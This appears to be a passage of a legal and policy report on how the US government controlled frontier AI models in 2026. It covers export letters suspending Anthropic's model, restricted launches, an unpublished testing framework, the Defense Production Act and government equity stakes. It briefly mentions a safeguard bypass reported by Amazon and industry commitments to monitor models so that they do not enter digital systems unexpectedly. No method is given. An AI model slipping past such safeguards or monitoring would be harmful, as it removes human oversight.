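In return, Anthropic promised to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and to report malicious activity. It also trained a new safety classifier to screen requests, and said the classifier blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. CAISI tested the new safeguards and called them "extraordinarily strong". Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its promises. The exact terms of those promises remain undisclosed.

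The government thus obtained a commitment about future models that it could not have demanded under the order of 2 June. No court has approved the method. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the letter, arguing in part that it exceeded the department's authority. The Export Control Reform Act exempts decisions under it from the Administrative Procedure Act, the usual basis for suing an agency, so a challenger has fewer arguments than Anthropic had against the Pentagon. And once Lutnick withdrew the letter, there was no order left to overturn. The case could well end without a ruling on whether a model is an export.

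### Choosing the early users

While Anthropic's models were offline, two White House offices asked OpenAI to release its next model, GPT-5.6, only to a small group of government-approved partners. It was the first time the government had asked an American company to restrict a model before its launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). An unnamed source told Axios that the reason was the model's "Mythos-like" capability.

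Sam Altman told his staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer", the Miami Herald reported. He also wrote that this was not OpenAI's preferred long-term arrangement. The public got GPT-5.6 on 9 July, about two weeks after the request. No law required OpenAI to wait, but it had just seen what Lutnick did to Anthropic. It had also confidentially filed for a stock market listing on 8 June, so a public fight would have been badly timed. Fear may not be the only reason it waited, because Axios's source said OpenAI had been working with officials on the release before Anthropic's models went offline.

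CNBC's disputed mid-July story, reposted as *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), suggested that the White House was routinely deciding who got access to frontier models. Quartz (2026) reported that a central body under a new programme called Gold Eagle would select the partners, and that companies would need its approval before including anyone in a launch. Quartz and The Next Web were both relaying CNBC, so their stories don't independently confirm its report.

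The evidence that officials chose who could use new models is stronger for June than for July. Lutnick's letter had an annex of approved users, and Altman wrote that the government approved individual customers, so officials did choose the early users of two models. It is uncertain whether they have done so for every strong model since then. The White House's denial and the CNBC story could both be accurate if officials decide who counts as a trusted partner but let the company set the public launch date.

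A place on the list is valuable because an early user can find and fix its own weak points before attackers have a comparable model. Under the June order, rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities should get help with cybersecurity, including covered models where appropriate, but companies with good contacts in Washington may find it easier to get on the list. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* describes membership as one of the most sought-after privileges in corporate America, and one that confuses people outside the administration. There is no public evidence that officials have rewarded political allies with access, but this would be hard to detect without published criteria.

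### The August framework

On 4 August the White House showed companies its framework for testing models but did not plan to publish it. Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller firms attended the meeting, according to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). Only a handful of companies were present when officials discussed the framework itself, according to a source in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026).

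Everything known about the framework's contents comes from such sources. It reportedly covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that present a national security risk, but does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk". Developers submit a model when it is nearly ready for launch. Officials from several parts of the administration then review it in a secure environment for up to 30 days, during which the developer's own employees may have only limited access. If that is right, the review would also restrict use inside the company, which many earlier proposals did not cover.

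Open-weight models appear to be outside the framework. Their developers avoid a delay, which could help companies trying to catch up, but Nolan reports that some worry customers will prefer closed models that seem to have government approval. The Chinese open-weight models that concern Washington most would also be outside the framework, although a voluntary review would probably never have included them, since Chinese labs have little reason to give the NSA unreleased models.

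### The Accord and the Super Intelligence Force

The Accord of 29 September deals more with how companies control their models than with when they release them. On 3 December, members of the president's AI task force and the six signatories agreed on dates, which CNA reported from a White House statement.

| Deadline | What the companies agreed to |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety |
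| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for internal controls that monitor alignment, so that models don't enter digital systems in unexpected ways |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum standards for these controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance |

The December deadline for the controls requires only an announcement of a process. The standards are due a month later, and the companies write them. The Accord has no legal force, so if a signatory misses a date, the White House gains no power to hold back its models. Other laws might help enforce the promises. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can sue a company that deceives consumers, and investors can sue a listed company, as Anthropic now is, for misleading them. Either case would be easier to bring if a company falsely claimed to have complied than if it missed a date, especially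 where it had promised only to "aim" for something.

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force days after meeting the heads of the largest AI companies, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. If the 120 days run from the announcement, the force's report is due on 1 February 2027. That is one day after the Accord's second deadline, so the report can contain little evidence about whether the new controls work.

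The force cannot license models or fine companies, but its members can use the powers of the agencies they lead. The December meeting suggests that the force now manages the Accord as well as writing a report. At that meeting, its members and the companies repeated a government assessment that AI companies' recent discoveries about cryptography posed no "immediate and widespread threat".

### The testers and the FTC

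Both decisions in June relied on technical judgement. Kessler named the Commerce Department's testing centre as the source of the government's risk assessments, and the centre's favourable view of Anthropic's new safeguards supported lifting the controls. The centre's independence so affects how far anyone can trust a decision to hold back a model. That independence is in some doubt because of the informal reporting to the White House that the Associated Press described in November, in a story also carried as PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026).

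The arrangement might be ordinary coordination, because a White House that has to decide quickly needs technical advice. No evidence has emerged that anyone altered a test result. Still, if the same office directs the testers and decides on access, an outsider cannot easily tell whether the evidence came before the decision. Judge Lin could check the order of events in the Pentagon case because Anthropic sued and the government filed its record, but when a company quietly accepts a request, the government files no such record.

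The FTC is also investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies, one of its officials confirmed to Reuters on 30 September. The commission can demand internal documents and sue over deceptive or unfair practices. It does not approve models before release, but an investigation can still affect negotiations over releases. The FTC's chairman also sits on the Super Intelligence Force, which asks the labs for voluntary commitments. This overlap doesn't show that the administration has used the inquiry as leverage, but a lab's lawyers would probably take it into account.

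### Compared with a licensing regime

In 2026 the labs asked for a law requiring testing, and Anthropic wanted the government to be able to block releases. A licensing regime would take that idea furthest. It differs from the administration's approach on five points.

| | The administration's approach | A typical licensing statute |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria | Classified benchmarks and an unpublished framework | Published requirements that a developer can read before it builds |
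| Deadlines | Up to 30 days for a voluntary review, but no time limit on an export letter | A fixed period for each decision |
| Reasons given | A general statement of risk in Anthropic's case | Written findings on each requirement |
| Appeal | None in the order or in Lutnick's final letter | A hearing at the agency, then a court |
| Equal treatment | A binding letter for one lab and a request to another | The same requirements for every developer above a threshold |

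If such a law had existed when Amazon reported its bypass, the regulator could still have suspended Fable that evening, provided the law allowed emergency orders. It would then have had to tell Anthropic which requirement the model failed. Anthropic could have replied that GPT-5.5 found the same flaws, and the regulator would have had to explain why it had suspended Fable but not GPT-5.5. There may have been a good explanation, such as greater danger if the bypass could be extended, but nobody had to give it under the export letter.

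Licensing has a serious disadvantage for the labs because a developer may not release anything until the regulator agrees. Under the June order, a developer that hears nothing from Washington may go ahead. Agencies can also be slow. The law gives the Food and Drug Administration 180 days to decide on a new medicine, yet a standard review usually takes ten months or more. Rivals could overtake an AI model in that time.

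Rules that apply equally to every lab can also burden start-ups more than large labs, which can afford more lawyers and testers. But the present arrangement has a similar problem, and the smaller firms can't even read the framework to estimate what it would cost them.

### Speed, and the complaint that the approach is ad hoc

The administration's best argument for its approach is that it lets officials act on a danger nobody foresaw. Congress had written no rule about bypassed safeguards, and debating one would have taken months. Lutnick could act by letter, restore access for critical infrastructure operators after two weeks while Fable stayed offline, and lift the remaining restrictions once Anthropic had improved its safeguards. There is also some justification for secrecy, because publishing a description of the hacking tests might help a developer train its model to pass them or show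 an adversary what the government can detect. Kessler told the House committee that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security".

Members of both parties were unhappy with how Commerce had acted. Representative Pramila Jayapal, a Democrat, was concerned about ad hoc enforcement. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that the administration increasingly made major policy in private letters to individual companies instead of rules that apply equally to all. BIS wanted to raise its enforcement budget from $122 million to $301 million, and Keith Self, a Republican, asked whether Congress should examine the agency's policies before paying for more enforcement. In August, *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reported that lawmakers were again attacking an "ad-hoc" strategy.

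The critics don't agree on a remedy. Representative Lori Trahan has co-sponsored a bipartisan bill, the FRONTIER Act, to have a civilian agency oversee frontier models. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, objects to what he calls a "de facto licensing regime", which he expects to be more burdensome than Biden's approach. Trahan's concern is that the public can't question the officials in charge, while Thierer thinks those officials have acquired too much power over companies. Both could accept published criteria, but a law that put a permanent regulator in charge would satisfy only Trahan.

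Representative Ami Bera asked Kessler whether the government could compel the next lab to come forward. Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the path in the June order. That answer makes it hard to describe the review as purely voluntary. It also assumes that courts would accept a second export letter, although no judge has yet ruled on the first.

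The argument about speed is strongest for the first few days of an emergency, but it doesn't explain why a company still can't find out, months later, what would lead to another ban. Mayer Brown pointed to a remedy that needs no new statute. Once BIS has identified the technical features that worry it, it could list them in 0Y521, a temporary export-control category for newly controlled items. Other developers could then check their models against the list before launch, and the government could still act quickly when a model met the description.

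## Ordering a company to serve: the Defense Production Act and emergency powers

The government can use exclusion and export controls to stop a company from supplying something, but it needs a different legal power to make a lab provide a service it has refused to provide. The main candidate is the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed to supply the Korean War. Hegseth never carried out his threat to use it against Anthropic, so no court has decided what the Act can require of an AI company.

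### The parts of the Act

The Act originally had seven titles. Congress let four of them lapse decades ago, and the other three keep their old numbers.

| Part | What it lets the president do | Example from 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Title I | Put defence orders first, make companies accept them, and allocate materials, services and facilities | Hegseth's threat to Anthropic |
| Title III | Expand production with loans, loan guarantees, purchases and subsidies | Money for a gas pipeline and power lines |
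| Title VII | Demand information from companies, and sponsor voluntary agreements among them | Talks among munitions makers |

Title I contains two powers of very different strength, as Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, explains. The power to set priorities moves the government to the front of the queue, and agencies use it regularly, including for software. It works through "rated orders":

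1. An agency marks a contract with a priority rating.
2. The company must normally accept the order, and must delay unrated work if it can't deliver both on time.
3. The company passes the rating on to its own suppliers. A cloud provider that runs a lab's model would then have to put the work first as well.

The president may also make a company accept contracts and may allocate goods and services "upon such conditions" as he thinks necessary for national defence. The government used the allocation power to ration aluminium and copper during the Korean War. James Baker, a former chief judge of the military's highest court, found that presidents have hardly used it since, so judges have had few chances to define its limits.

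To control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market, the president must make an extra finding that the material is scarce and essential to national defence, and that the military can't otherwise get enough without causing real hardship to civilian buyers. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) presents this as a condition on Title I generally, but the statute attaches it only to control of the civilian market. An order for one department's access to Claude would probably not require this finding.

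Title III relies on money instead of compulsion. Republicans set aside $1 billion for it in 2025, and the administration has interpreted "national defense" broadly. In October 2026 it announced $42 million for a pipeline from Pennsylvania to New York and up to $50 million for electricity transmission in Virginia and West Virginia, according to Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026). One of Trump's formal findings describes transformers and transmission lines as essential to national defence, and he could probably justify subsidies for a data centre's power supply similarly. But purchases and subsidies above $50 million for a single shortfall usually need an act of Congress.

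Title VII gives companies that cooperate on a national defence problem a legal defence against antitrust suits. In June, Trump authorised Hegseth to arrange such cooperation among munitions makers, according to CBS News' *Trump invokes Defense Production Act to boost weapons manufacturing*. A similar agreement could in principle help the labs set the joint safety standards that Amodei wants, since antitrust law is one of the obstacles. But the government has to sponsor the agreement and tie it to national defence, and Trump opposes a slowdown.

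### Penalties, payment and liability

Wilfully disobeying a Title I order is a crime, punishable by a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. The fine would be trivial for a frontier lab, but the prospect of prison might well worry its executives. The government can also ask a court for an injunction. If the company disobeyed it, the judge could impose much larger fines for contempt.

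The government pays the contract price for what it orders under Title I, which therefore has no separate compensation formula. Commerce Department regulations forbid the company to charge more than it would for a comparable unrated order. This limit works for steel, which has a market price, but would be harder to apply to a version of Claude that Anthropic had never sold to anyone.

The Act protects a company from damages caused by complying with an order. A bank whose AI service slowed down because the Pentagon had priority could therefore not recover its losses from the lab. But the Act does not oblige the government to cover the company's costs if someone sues anyway. The chemical companies in *Hercules v. United States* (1996) had made the herbicide Agent Orange for the military under contracts backed by the Act. They later settled with veterans who said it had made them ill, then sought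 reimbursement from the government, which the Supreme Court refused. A lab that removed safeguards under orders might also be unable to recover its costs from the government if its model then contributed to somebody's death.

### How long the Act remains in force

Most of the Act is temporary. Those provisions lapsed at the end of September 2025, and in November Congress revived them until 30 January 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025). A further extension ran to 30 September 2026.

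Trump signed the latest extension of the Defense Production Act on 2 September as part of a stopgap spending law (White House's *Congressional Bill H.R. 6500 Signed into Law* (2026)). The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026) moves the Act's expiry to 11 December 2026, and The Trucker's *Surface transportation among projects funded by new CR signed by Trump* (2026) lists defence production among the authorities that the signed law extended. The Act was therefore still in force in early December, but was due to expire within days.

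On 30 November, another stopgap looked inevitable, but the parties had not agreed on one, according to CBS News' *Congress returns with short timeline to avoid government shutdown*. The White House suggested that it could run until 31 March. The stopgap would need a clause extending the Act, because funding the agencies would not renew it. Without that clause, the president would lose the power to issue new Title I orders, but the rules on liability and voluntary agreements would remain in force because they have no expiry date.

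A pending bill, H.R. 7688, would renew the Act for longer, until September 2031. A House committee approved it by 41 votes to 0 in April. The bill would also restrict Title I's priority powers to national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies, but this would not be a serious limit, because the president declares national emergencies himself. An amendment proposed in June and published by the House Rules Committee (2026) would cap his control of the civilian market at one year, with up to 180 days more if he reported to Congress. The renewal bill had no Senate companion in August, and it will lapse when the present Congress ends in early January unless both houses pass it.

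### Biden's demand for information

The government has already used the Act on AI developers, but only to collect information. In October 2023, President Joe Biden's Executive Order 14110 relied on Title VII to require reports from companies training very large models. The main threshold was 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, ten times the figure in Anthropic's later proposal. Companies had to report on their training, their protection of the model weights, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately look for dangerous behaviour.

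The Commerce Department proposed a rule in September 2024 to make the reports quarterly, but had not finalized it when Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. Some Republicans had called the reporting requirement overreach, but Rozenshtein points out that Hegseth's threat a year later was far more coercive.

The 2023 order helps the government because a lab can hardly claim that the Act has nothing to do with AI after the industry spent over a year under reporting rules based on it. But a company that has to describe its safety tests still controls its product, so the precedent offers little support for an order to change the product.

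### The threat to Anthropic

At the 24 February meeting, Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns. He said that instead of excluding Anthropic, he might use the Act to declare the company essential to national security and make it provide Claude without its restrictions. Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, gave this account, and the government did not dispute it, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

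Democratic senators Elizabeth Warren and Andy Kim objected that Congress had passed the Act to mobilise the country's resources in emergencies (Senate Banking Committee's *Warren, Kim Statement on Reports Secretary Hegseth May Use DPA*). Lawfare reported that by 27 February the administration had apparently dropped the idea in favour of excluding the company.

Hegseth's reasons for changing course can only be inferred. An order under the Act would have kept the Pentagon dependent on a supplier he had come to distrust, and it would have gone to court quickly. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer who has studied the Act's application to AI, expected Anthropic to comply under protest and ask for a temporary restraining order, which a judge can grant within days. Hegseth also had alternatives, since according to Rozenshtein other leading AI companies had reportedly accepted the Pentagon's terms for unclassified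 work, and xAI had accepted them for classified work too. Excluding Anthropic let him punish the company at once without having to defend a new reading of Title I.

The threat to use the Act later damaged the government's case. Judge Lin observed that using it would have meant that Anthropic was essential to national security "rather than a threat to it". Her inference is strong against the specific charge of sabotage, because a department that truly feared hidden flaws in Claude would be unlikely to force Anthropic to keep supplying it. It is weaker against the Pentagon's broader complaint, which was more or less that Anthropic was both essential and unreliable.

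### Existing access, delivered first

What Title I allows depends on what the government orders. Suppose the Pentagon already uses Claude, as it did in February 2026, under a contract that forbids mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Suppose also that chips are scarce, Anthropic can't serve all its customers at full speed, and the Pentagon issues a rated order for the service it already buys.

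Anthropic would almost certainly have to comply. It sells this product, the Pentagon accepts its usual terms, and the order would only require Anthropic to serve the Pentagon before other customers. A free-speech objection would be very weak because the company already offers the service voluntarily.

The amount of computing capacity demanded could still cause a dispute. If the Pentagon demanded most of Anthropic's, hospitals and software companies might lose their service. Anthropic could then argue that the government was really controlling the civilian market, which would require the president to make the finding about scarcity and hardship.

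This power was no use to Hegseth in February because he wanted different terms rather than faster service. It has become harder to use against Anthropic since the Pentagon excluded the company, because officials can't easily order Claude urgently while maintaining that it is too risky for their systems. They could use the power much more easily with OpenAI or Google if military demand outgrew the available chips.

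### The same model without the contract's limits

The hardest demand to judge would be a Pentagon order that Anthropic supply the same model but drop the two bans from the contract. Hegseth was apparently threatening this in February.

The government's best argument is that the product would stay the same, because Claude would keep its weights and abilities and only the contract would change. The later court record supports this by showing that the bans existed only in the contract. The government could then rely on the broad power to allocate services "upon such conditions" as the president considers necessary.

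The ordinary rules for rated orders let a company refuse a buyer who won't meet its "regularly established terms of sale or payment". Anthropic could say that it had never sold Claude to the military without the two bans. The government would reply that Anthropic changes its terms for important customers, and had already offered to give up most of its other restrictions. The Commerce Department can also override this ground for refusal. Hegseth would therefore have needed help from Lutnick or Trump, which he could presumably have got.

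Anthropic argues more broadly that its limits are part of the service. On this view, unrestricted Claude is a new product that the company offers to nobody, and a law about supplying the military's needs does not clearly let the president invent a product and order a company to sell it. One objection is that a lorry is the same whether or not the buyer promises to keep it off the battlefield. In Anthropic's favour, an insurance policy without its exclusions is a different policy, because the seller has taken on different risks.

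Bullock thought neither argument was "a slam dunk". Rozenshtein thinks the broad allocation language arguably favours the government, which seems right as a reading of the words. Anthropic might have a better chance by arguing that the order was unnecessary, since Hegseth had just said that other suppliers would accept his terms. But the statute requires only that the president consider an order "necessary or appropriate", and judges are reluctant to second-guess him about defence.

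The Act contains one protection that resembles a conscience clause. The government may not use Title I to make a private person help with chemical or biological warfare unless the president or a cabinet-level official authorises it. Congress wrote no such limit for surveillance or autonomous weapons. A government lawyer could use that omission against Anthropic, though Congress can hardly have deliberately left out autonomous weapons when it first drafted the Act.

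The Pentagon might also gain less from winning the order than it expected. The order would remove the risk of breaching the contract, but not the refusals trained into Claude.

### A retrained model

The most far-reaching demand would be for Anthropic to train the refusals out of Claude. The company's statutory argument is much stronger against this demand, because a retrained model looks like a new product.

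Agencies such as the Federal Emergency Management Agency have claimed that the Defense Production Act lets them order things a company doesn't normally make. Baker disagrees, arguing that a power of that size "ought to be clearly stated in the law". The regulations partly support him, since they let a company reject a rated order for "an item not supplied or for a service not performed" unless the Commerce Department directs otherwise.

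Some of the Act's text supports the government. Its definition of "services" includes the development of a critical technology item, and officials could describe retraining Claude as such development. They could also point out that training models is Anthropic's business and that it already makes a special version for national security customers. An order to adapt a model is closer to the company's normal work than an order to build tanks would be.

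Anthropic could invoke the major questions doctrine, under which courts expect Congress to grant the executive powers of great economic or political importance in clear words. In *Learning Resources v. Trump*, decided four days before Hegseth's ultimatum, the Supreme Court ruled that emergency powers did not authorise Trump's tariffs. The doctrine's weight in a case about the Defense Production Act is uncertain, because only three of the six justices in the majority relied on it and the Act contains explicit words of compulsion that the tariff statute lacked.

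The closest precedent for a forced change to software is the FBI's attempt to make Apple unlock iPhones in 2015 and 2016. The FBI relied on the All Writs Act, an old law that helps courts carry out their existing powers. In a New York case, a magistrate judge refused because the government was asking for authority "that Congress chose not to confer". The Defense Production Act gives the government a stronger legal basis because Congress meant it to compel companies, but a judge might still hesitate to make a company change its product to do something it was deliberately designed not to do.

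Compelled training could also violate the First Amendment, which restricts the government's power to make people express views they reject. Anthropic would compare its choices about Claude's behaviour to an editor's. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court recognised that some decisions about what an algorithm displays are protected expression, but several justices doubted how far that protection extends. It is unclear whether it covers training an AI model.

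The government would argue that it wants a working tool, not Anthropic's opinions. This argument is persuasive for a classified model that sorts images or proposes targets, since few people will see the output and none is likely to take it for the company's view. It is less persuasive for a public chatbot that discusses war and surveillance under Anthropic's name. The speech claim therefore seems stronger against an order to change the commercial Claude than against an order for a separate military version. Anthropic could still object that its engineers would have to choose which values to build into the military version, and that the government was dictating those choices.

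Even a lawful order could fail. The Act binds the company, but its researchers may resign. Those who stay might train the model to stop refusing one kind of request and leave other refusals that nobody had thought to test. The government would have to prove that they had failed deliberately, which is difficult because competent researchers also get unexpected results. The government could much more easily check whether a factory had delivered a thousand shells than whether a lab had done its best.

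Rozenshtein argues that Hegseth didn't need to win in court because a credible threat might be enough. The evidence from February is mixed. Anthropic publicly refused the terms two days later, despite facing both compulsion and exclusion. A lab with nervous investors or fewer customers might have given in.

### Emergency powers beyond the Act

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 has a different purpose from the Defense Production Act and much harsher penalties, with prison terms of up to 20 years for wilful violations. Once the president declares an emergency over a threat that comes largely from abroad, he can block or regulate dealings in property in which a foreign country or national has an interest. He could use the act to stop an American lab from serving a Chinese company or to freeze a foreign investor's shares. Trump relied on it in January 2021 to order rules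 that would require cloud providers to verify their foreign customers.

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act would be a poor basis for ordering a lab to work for the Pentagon, because the act deals with foreign threats and both parties are American. A government lawyer might argue that every large lab has some foreign shareholders and that their interest is enough, but that reading would bring many American companies under the act. In the tariff case, six justices refused to read the president's power to "regulate" imports as a power to tax them, so they would probably be wary of reading it as a power to force a company to work for the government.

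The 1977 law also exempts information and informational materials, such as books and films. Federal judges relied partly on this exemption in 2020 when they blocked Trump's restrictions on TikTok. A lab could argue that it also covers a model's written answers, although a court might treat working attack code differently from an essay.

Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934 lets the president close facilities for wire communication or put them under government control, with compensation for the owners, if he proclaims that there is a war or a threat of war. The war with Iran might make such a proclamation easier to justify in 2026. The president could then perhaps cut the lines that connect a data centre to its customers, but no president has used the section to shut down any part of the internet. It is also doubtful that a data centre counts as a communication facility merely because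 people reach it online. Even if it did, the section would not let the president make a lab's researchers train or alter a model.

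## Taking a share of the company

Trump says he won't nationalise the labs, but he may want the government to own part of them. On 28 September 2026 TIME's interviewers asked him why the government didn't take shares in the labs, as it had in the chipmaker Intel. "I might. Maybe I could do that," he replied, according to Stan (2026) in *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*. The idea had come from OpenAI more than a year earlier.

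### From OpenAI's pitch to the June talks

Sam Altman suggested to the administration in early 2025 that the government take stakes in AI companies. His idea was for several companies to donate shares to a common fund, according to Dlouhy, Hordern and Ghaffary in *Trump signals interest in US govt holding stakes in leading AI companies*. In April 2026 OpenAI published a version of the plan, which it called a public wealth fund. Axios' *Trump* (2026) reported that people in the industry talked about stakes of 1 to 5%.

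On 4 June the news site NOTUS reported that officials had held preliminary talks with AI companies about buying shares, according to Reuters' *Trump says his team will ‘look into’ US taking stake*. Trump confirmed his interest the next day and said he had already spoken to the companies. His comments surprised some of the leading companies, according to four people cited in the Washington Examiner's *Trump blindsided some AI companies with government equity talk*. Trump hoped that people would like AI better if they shared in the profits. The same week, Senator Bernie Sanders announced a much larger plan, and Altman met him on Capitol Hill.

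Semafor reported that two cabinet members had different plans for the shares. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted to put them towards Trump Accounts, the investment accounts for children that Congress created in 2025. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick preferred a sovereign wealth fund, a pool of investments that the state owns. Bessent's plan would spread the wealth among millions of families and leave the government without a large block of votes. But the law limits Trump Accounts to funds that track a broad index of American companies, so officials would have to sell the labs' shares first or ask Congress to change the rules. Lutnick's plan would let the government keep the shares and any votes attached to them. Trump had ordered work on a sovereign wealth fund in February 2025, but officials gave up on it that year because of worries about the national debt.

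On 2 July the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had proposed giving the government 5% of the company. Altman wanted Anthropic, Google and Meta to give up stakes of the same size, according to *OpenAI proposes 5% stake for US government amid Washington pressure* (Avcioglu, 2026). The shares would go into a fund like the Alaska Permanent Fund, which invests the state's oil wealth and pays residents a yearly dividend.

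Anthropic seems to have stayed out of these talks. A source told Reuters in July that the company had not discussed government ownership with the administration, according to CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*, and the administration also denied any such discussions. Anthropic doesn't object to public ownership in principle, since it has suggested national wealth funds with stakes in AI. Its bad relations with the Pentagon and the Commerce Department may better explain its absence.

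### What 5% of OpenAI is worth

Investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion in March. By the autumn it was reportedly seeking to raise money at a valuation of $1.4 trillion. The per-person figures below assume a population of 340 million.

| | At $852 billion | At $1.4 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| Value of a 5% stake | $42.6 billion | $70 billion |
| One payment per person if the government sold it all | About $125 | About $206 |
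| Yearly payment per person if it paid out 5% of the value | About $6 | About $10 |
| Value of a 50% stake | $426 billion | $700 billion |
| Share that the $8.9 billion put into Intel would buy | 1.0% | 0.6% |

Trump promised to make people "rich", but ten dollars a year would not do that. The payment would be larger if every big AI company contributed, or if the shares rose as steeply as Intel's did. But Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, told Semafor that he expected no normal dividends from AI companies for a very long time. Without dividends, a fund could pay households only by selling shares or borrowing.

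### Votes, vetoes and board seats

An ordinary share usually carries a vote and a claim on profits. Whoever has most of the votes can normally choose the directors, who appoint the chief executive. A shareholder with 5% can't do this alone, but may have some influence if the other owners are divided. A board seat gives its holder a vote on major decisions and access to confidential papers. Some investors negotiate information rights, which entitle them to reports that other shareholders don't see. A golden share is a single special share that lets its owner veto certain decisions, even if it carries no claim on profits.

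In August 2025, the government took a large stake in Intel but gained little power over the company. It received 433.3 million shares, about 9.9% of the company, for $8.9 billion, or roughly $20.50 a share. Intel's filing described the holding as passive, with no board seat and no governance or information rights, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump administration eyes Nvidia equity stake amid China chip security concerns*. The government also agreed to vote with Intel's board on most matters. According to SAN's *The government may become a part-owner of OpenAI*, it can buy another 5% if Intel gives up majority control of its chip manufacturing, which discourages Intel from selling its factories.

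The US Steel deal is almost the reverse. Trump approved the company's sale to Japan's Nippon Steel in June 2025 in exchange for a golden share, which cost the government nothing and pays it nothing. US Steel's amended charter requires the president's consent before it moves its headquarters from Pittsburgh, shifts production or jobs abroad, or closes certain plants. The government can also appoint a director. That September, US Steel dropped a plan to stop processing steel at its plant in Granite City, Illinois, after Lutnick threatened to use the veto, according to the Wall Street Journal.

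A golden share in a lab could therefore matter much more than 5% of its stock. For example, it might let the president veto a decision to stop serving the military or to move model weights abroad. The government was able to get a golden share in US Steel because it can block foreign takeovers on national security grounds. It could have similar leverage over a lab if a foreign investor wanted a large enough stake.

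Control of OpenAI depends on more than share ownership. Since its restructuring in October 2025, the business has been a public benefit corporation, whose directors must consider a stated public purpose as well as profit. The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation has a special right to appoint and remove those directors, although it owned only about 26% of the shares then. The government could therefore pay $700 billion for half of OpenAI and still need the Foundation's cooperation, or a change to the company's charter, to choose the board. A stake that size could still block a merger, which under Delaware law normally needs the votes of a majority of the shares.

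The other labs have similar obstacles. Mark Zuckerberg controls Meta through shares with ten votes each, so a fund with 5% of Meta's ordinary shares could not outvote him.

A president does not always need shares to influence who runs a company. On 12 November, Jensen Huang stepped down as head of Nvidia, in which the government owned no stake, after admitting an affair with a Chinese tech executive whom American officials suspect of spying. The board reinstated him on 23 November after personal outreach from Trump, according to Yeni Şafak's *Trump seriously considering US equity stake in Nvidia, report says*.

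### The Sanders bill

Sanders introduced the American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act on 18 June. It would impose a one-time 50% tax, payable in stock, on companies with at least $200 million a year in sales from AI models, data centres, computing infrastructure or advanced robotics. They would owe it 90 days after the bill became law, and companies that reached the threshold later would owe it too.

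A company with 100 shares could give the public half of the business by issuing another 100 to the fund, which would halve every existing owner's stake. The fund would have to receive each type of equity in proportion, according to a summary of the bill, *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*. If a company's founders had shares with extra votes, the fund would get shares of that type too.

A commission of seven would manage the fund. The president would nominate its members from a list supplied by Congress, the Senate would confirm them, and no more than four could belong to one party. One member would be an expert in AI safety. The commission would use its votes "to block decisions that hurt the American people", according to *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from the senator's office. Exactly half of the votes is enough to block a proposal,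 but not to pass one if every other shareholder votes against it.

Sanders puts the fund's value at $7 trillion. Paying out 5% of that each year would give every American a little over $1,000. He says the companies would bear the losses if AI shares fell. The fund would lose value too, though taxpayers would not have paid for the shares.

Large companies such as Google and Meta would have to separate their AI businesses from the rest within 90 days. The two parts could not own each other, lend to each other or share directors, according to Leddy in *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity*. Meeting that deadline would be extremely difficult, because Google runs the same data centres and models for search, advertising and AI services.

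Trump said that he and Sanders "aren't that far apart" on economics, but their plans have different purposes. Sanders wants the public to be able to slow AI down, while Trump wants a voluntary arrangement that makes money and keeps the industry growing. Trump therefore has little reason to want a fund that votes against expansion. Sanders would also put the fund's votes outside the president's direct control, which a president who values his own discretion would probably dislike.

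Critics told The Center Square that the bill would put American AI companies at a disadvantage and drive them abroad. Sanders tried to prevent such moves by taxing companies that move their legal home abroad but keep their management in the United States. Investors would still have good reason to fund foreign labs. They would also argue in court that the government was taking their property without compensation, whatever Congress called it. Tad DeHaven of the libertarian Cato Institute rejects Sanders's comparison with Norway and Alaska, whose funds invest income from resources their governments already owned or controlled.

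Roll Call (2026) judged the bill unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. It lapses when the current Congress ends in January, and even if the Democrats reintroduce it, Trump can veto it.

### The legal authority for a stake

No general law lets a president buy shares in whatever company he likes. The government didn't need new money for its stake in Intel. It paid with $5.7 billion in unpaid grants under the CHIPS Act, a 2022 law to support chipmaking, and $3.2 billion from a military chip programme called Secure Enclave, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Floats US Government Stake in NVIDIA* (2026). It's debatable whether Congress meant the government to buy shares with that money, but Intel agreed to the exchange and had little reason to sue.

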